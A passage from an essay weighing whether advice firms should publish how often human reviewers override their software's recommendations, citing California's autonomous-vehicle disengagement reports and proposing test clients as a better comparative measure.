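The best argument for publication is that outsiders otherwise have to take a firm's word for how well it supervises its software. Public reports gave campaigners and journalists in California something specific to question. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, says eight companies had to clarify vague explanations in their 2017 reports after the DMV intervened. Supporters could also argue that criticism of an imperfect measure leads to a better one, and California eventually replaced its measure with more precise ones.

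That took more than a decade, however, and in the meantime people used the figures to rank companies, which the DMV had not designed them for. Companies that criticised the measure also advertised their own results. Reuters reported that Waymo, in a 2019 blog post, called for data beyond disengagements and also noted that its own rate had halved. Advice firms would probably do the same with override rates, and newspapers would print league tables even if a footnote explained the definitions.

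A published rate could also give clients false comfort, because careful and careless reviewers can produce the same 7.5% rate. Publishing it would reward firms for a respectable rate regardless of how carefully their reviewers worked, and would encourage the tactics described above.

For now, the case for publishing each firm's override rate is weak. It would be more useful for firms to publish the share of recommendations that a person checks before delivery, what the check covers and how a client can request one. The share checked can also mislead, because a firm could reach 100% by giving reviewers 30 seconds per recommendation. A supervisor would still need to see review times and test results.

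A supervisor that wanted to compare firms could get a better measure by sending the same made-up clients to each firm and publishing how many received unsuitable advice. The firms' own definitions and logs would not affect the result. The test would measure the software and the reviewers together, which is what matters to a client. It would need many test clients, though. If a firm gave unsuitable advice to five of 50, its true failure rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, which is too wide a range for ranking firms.
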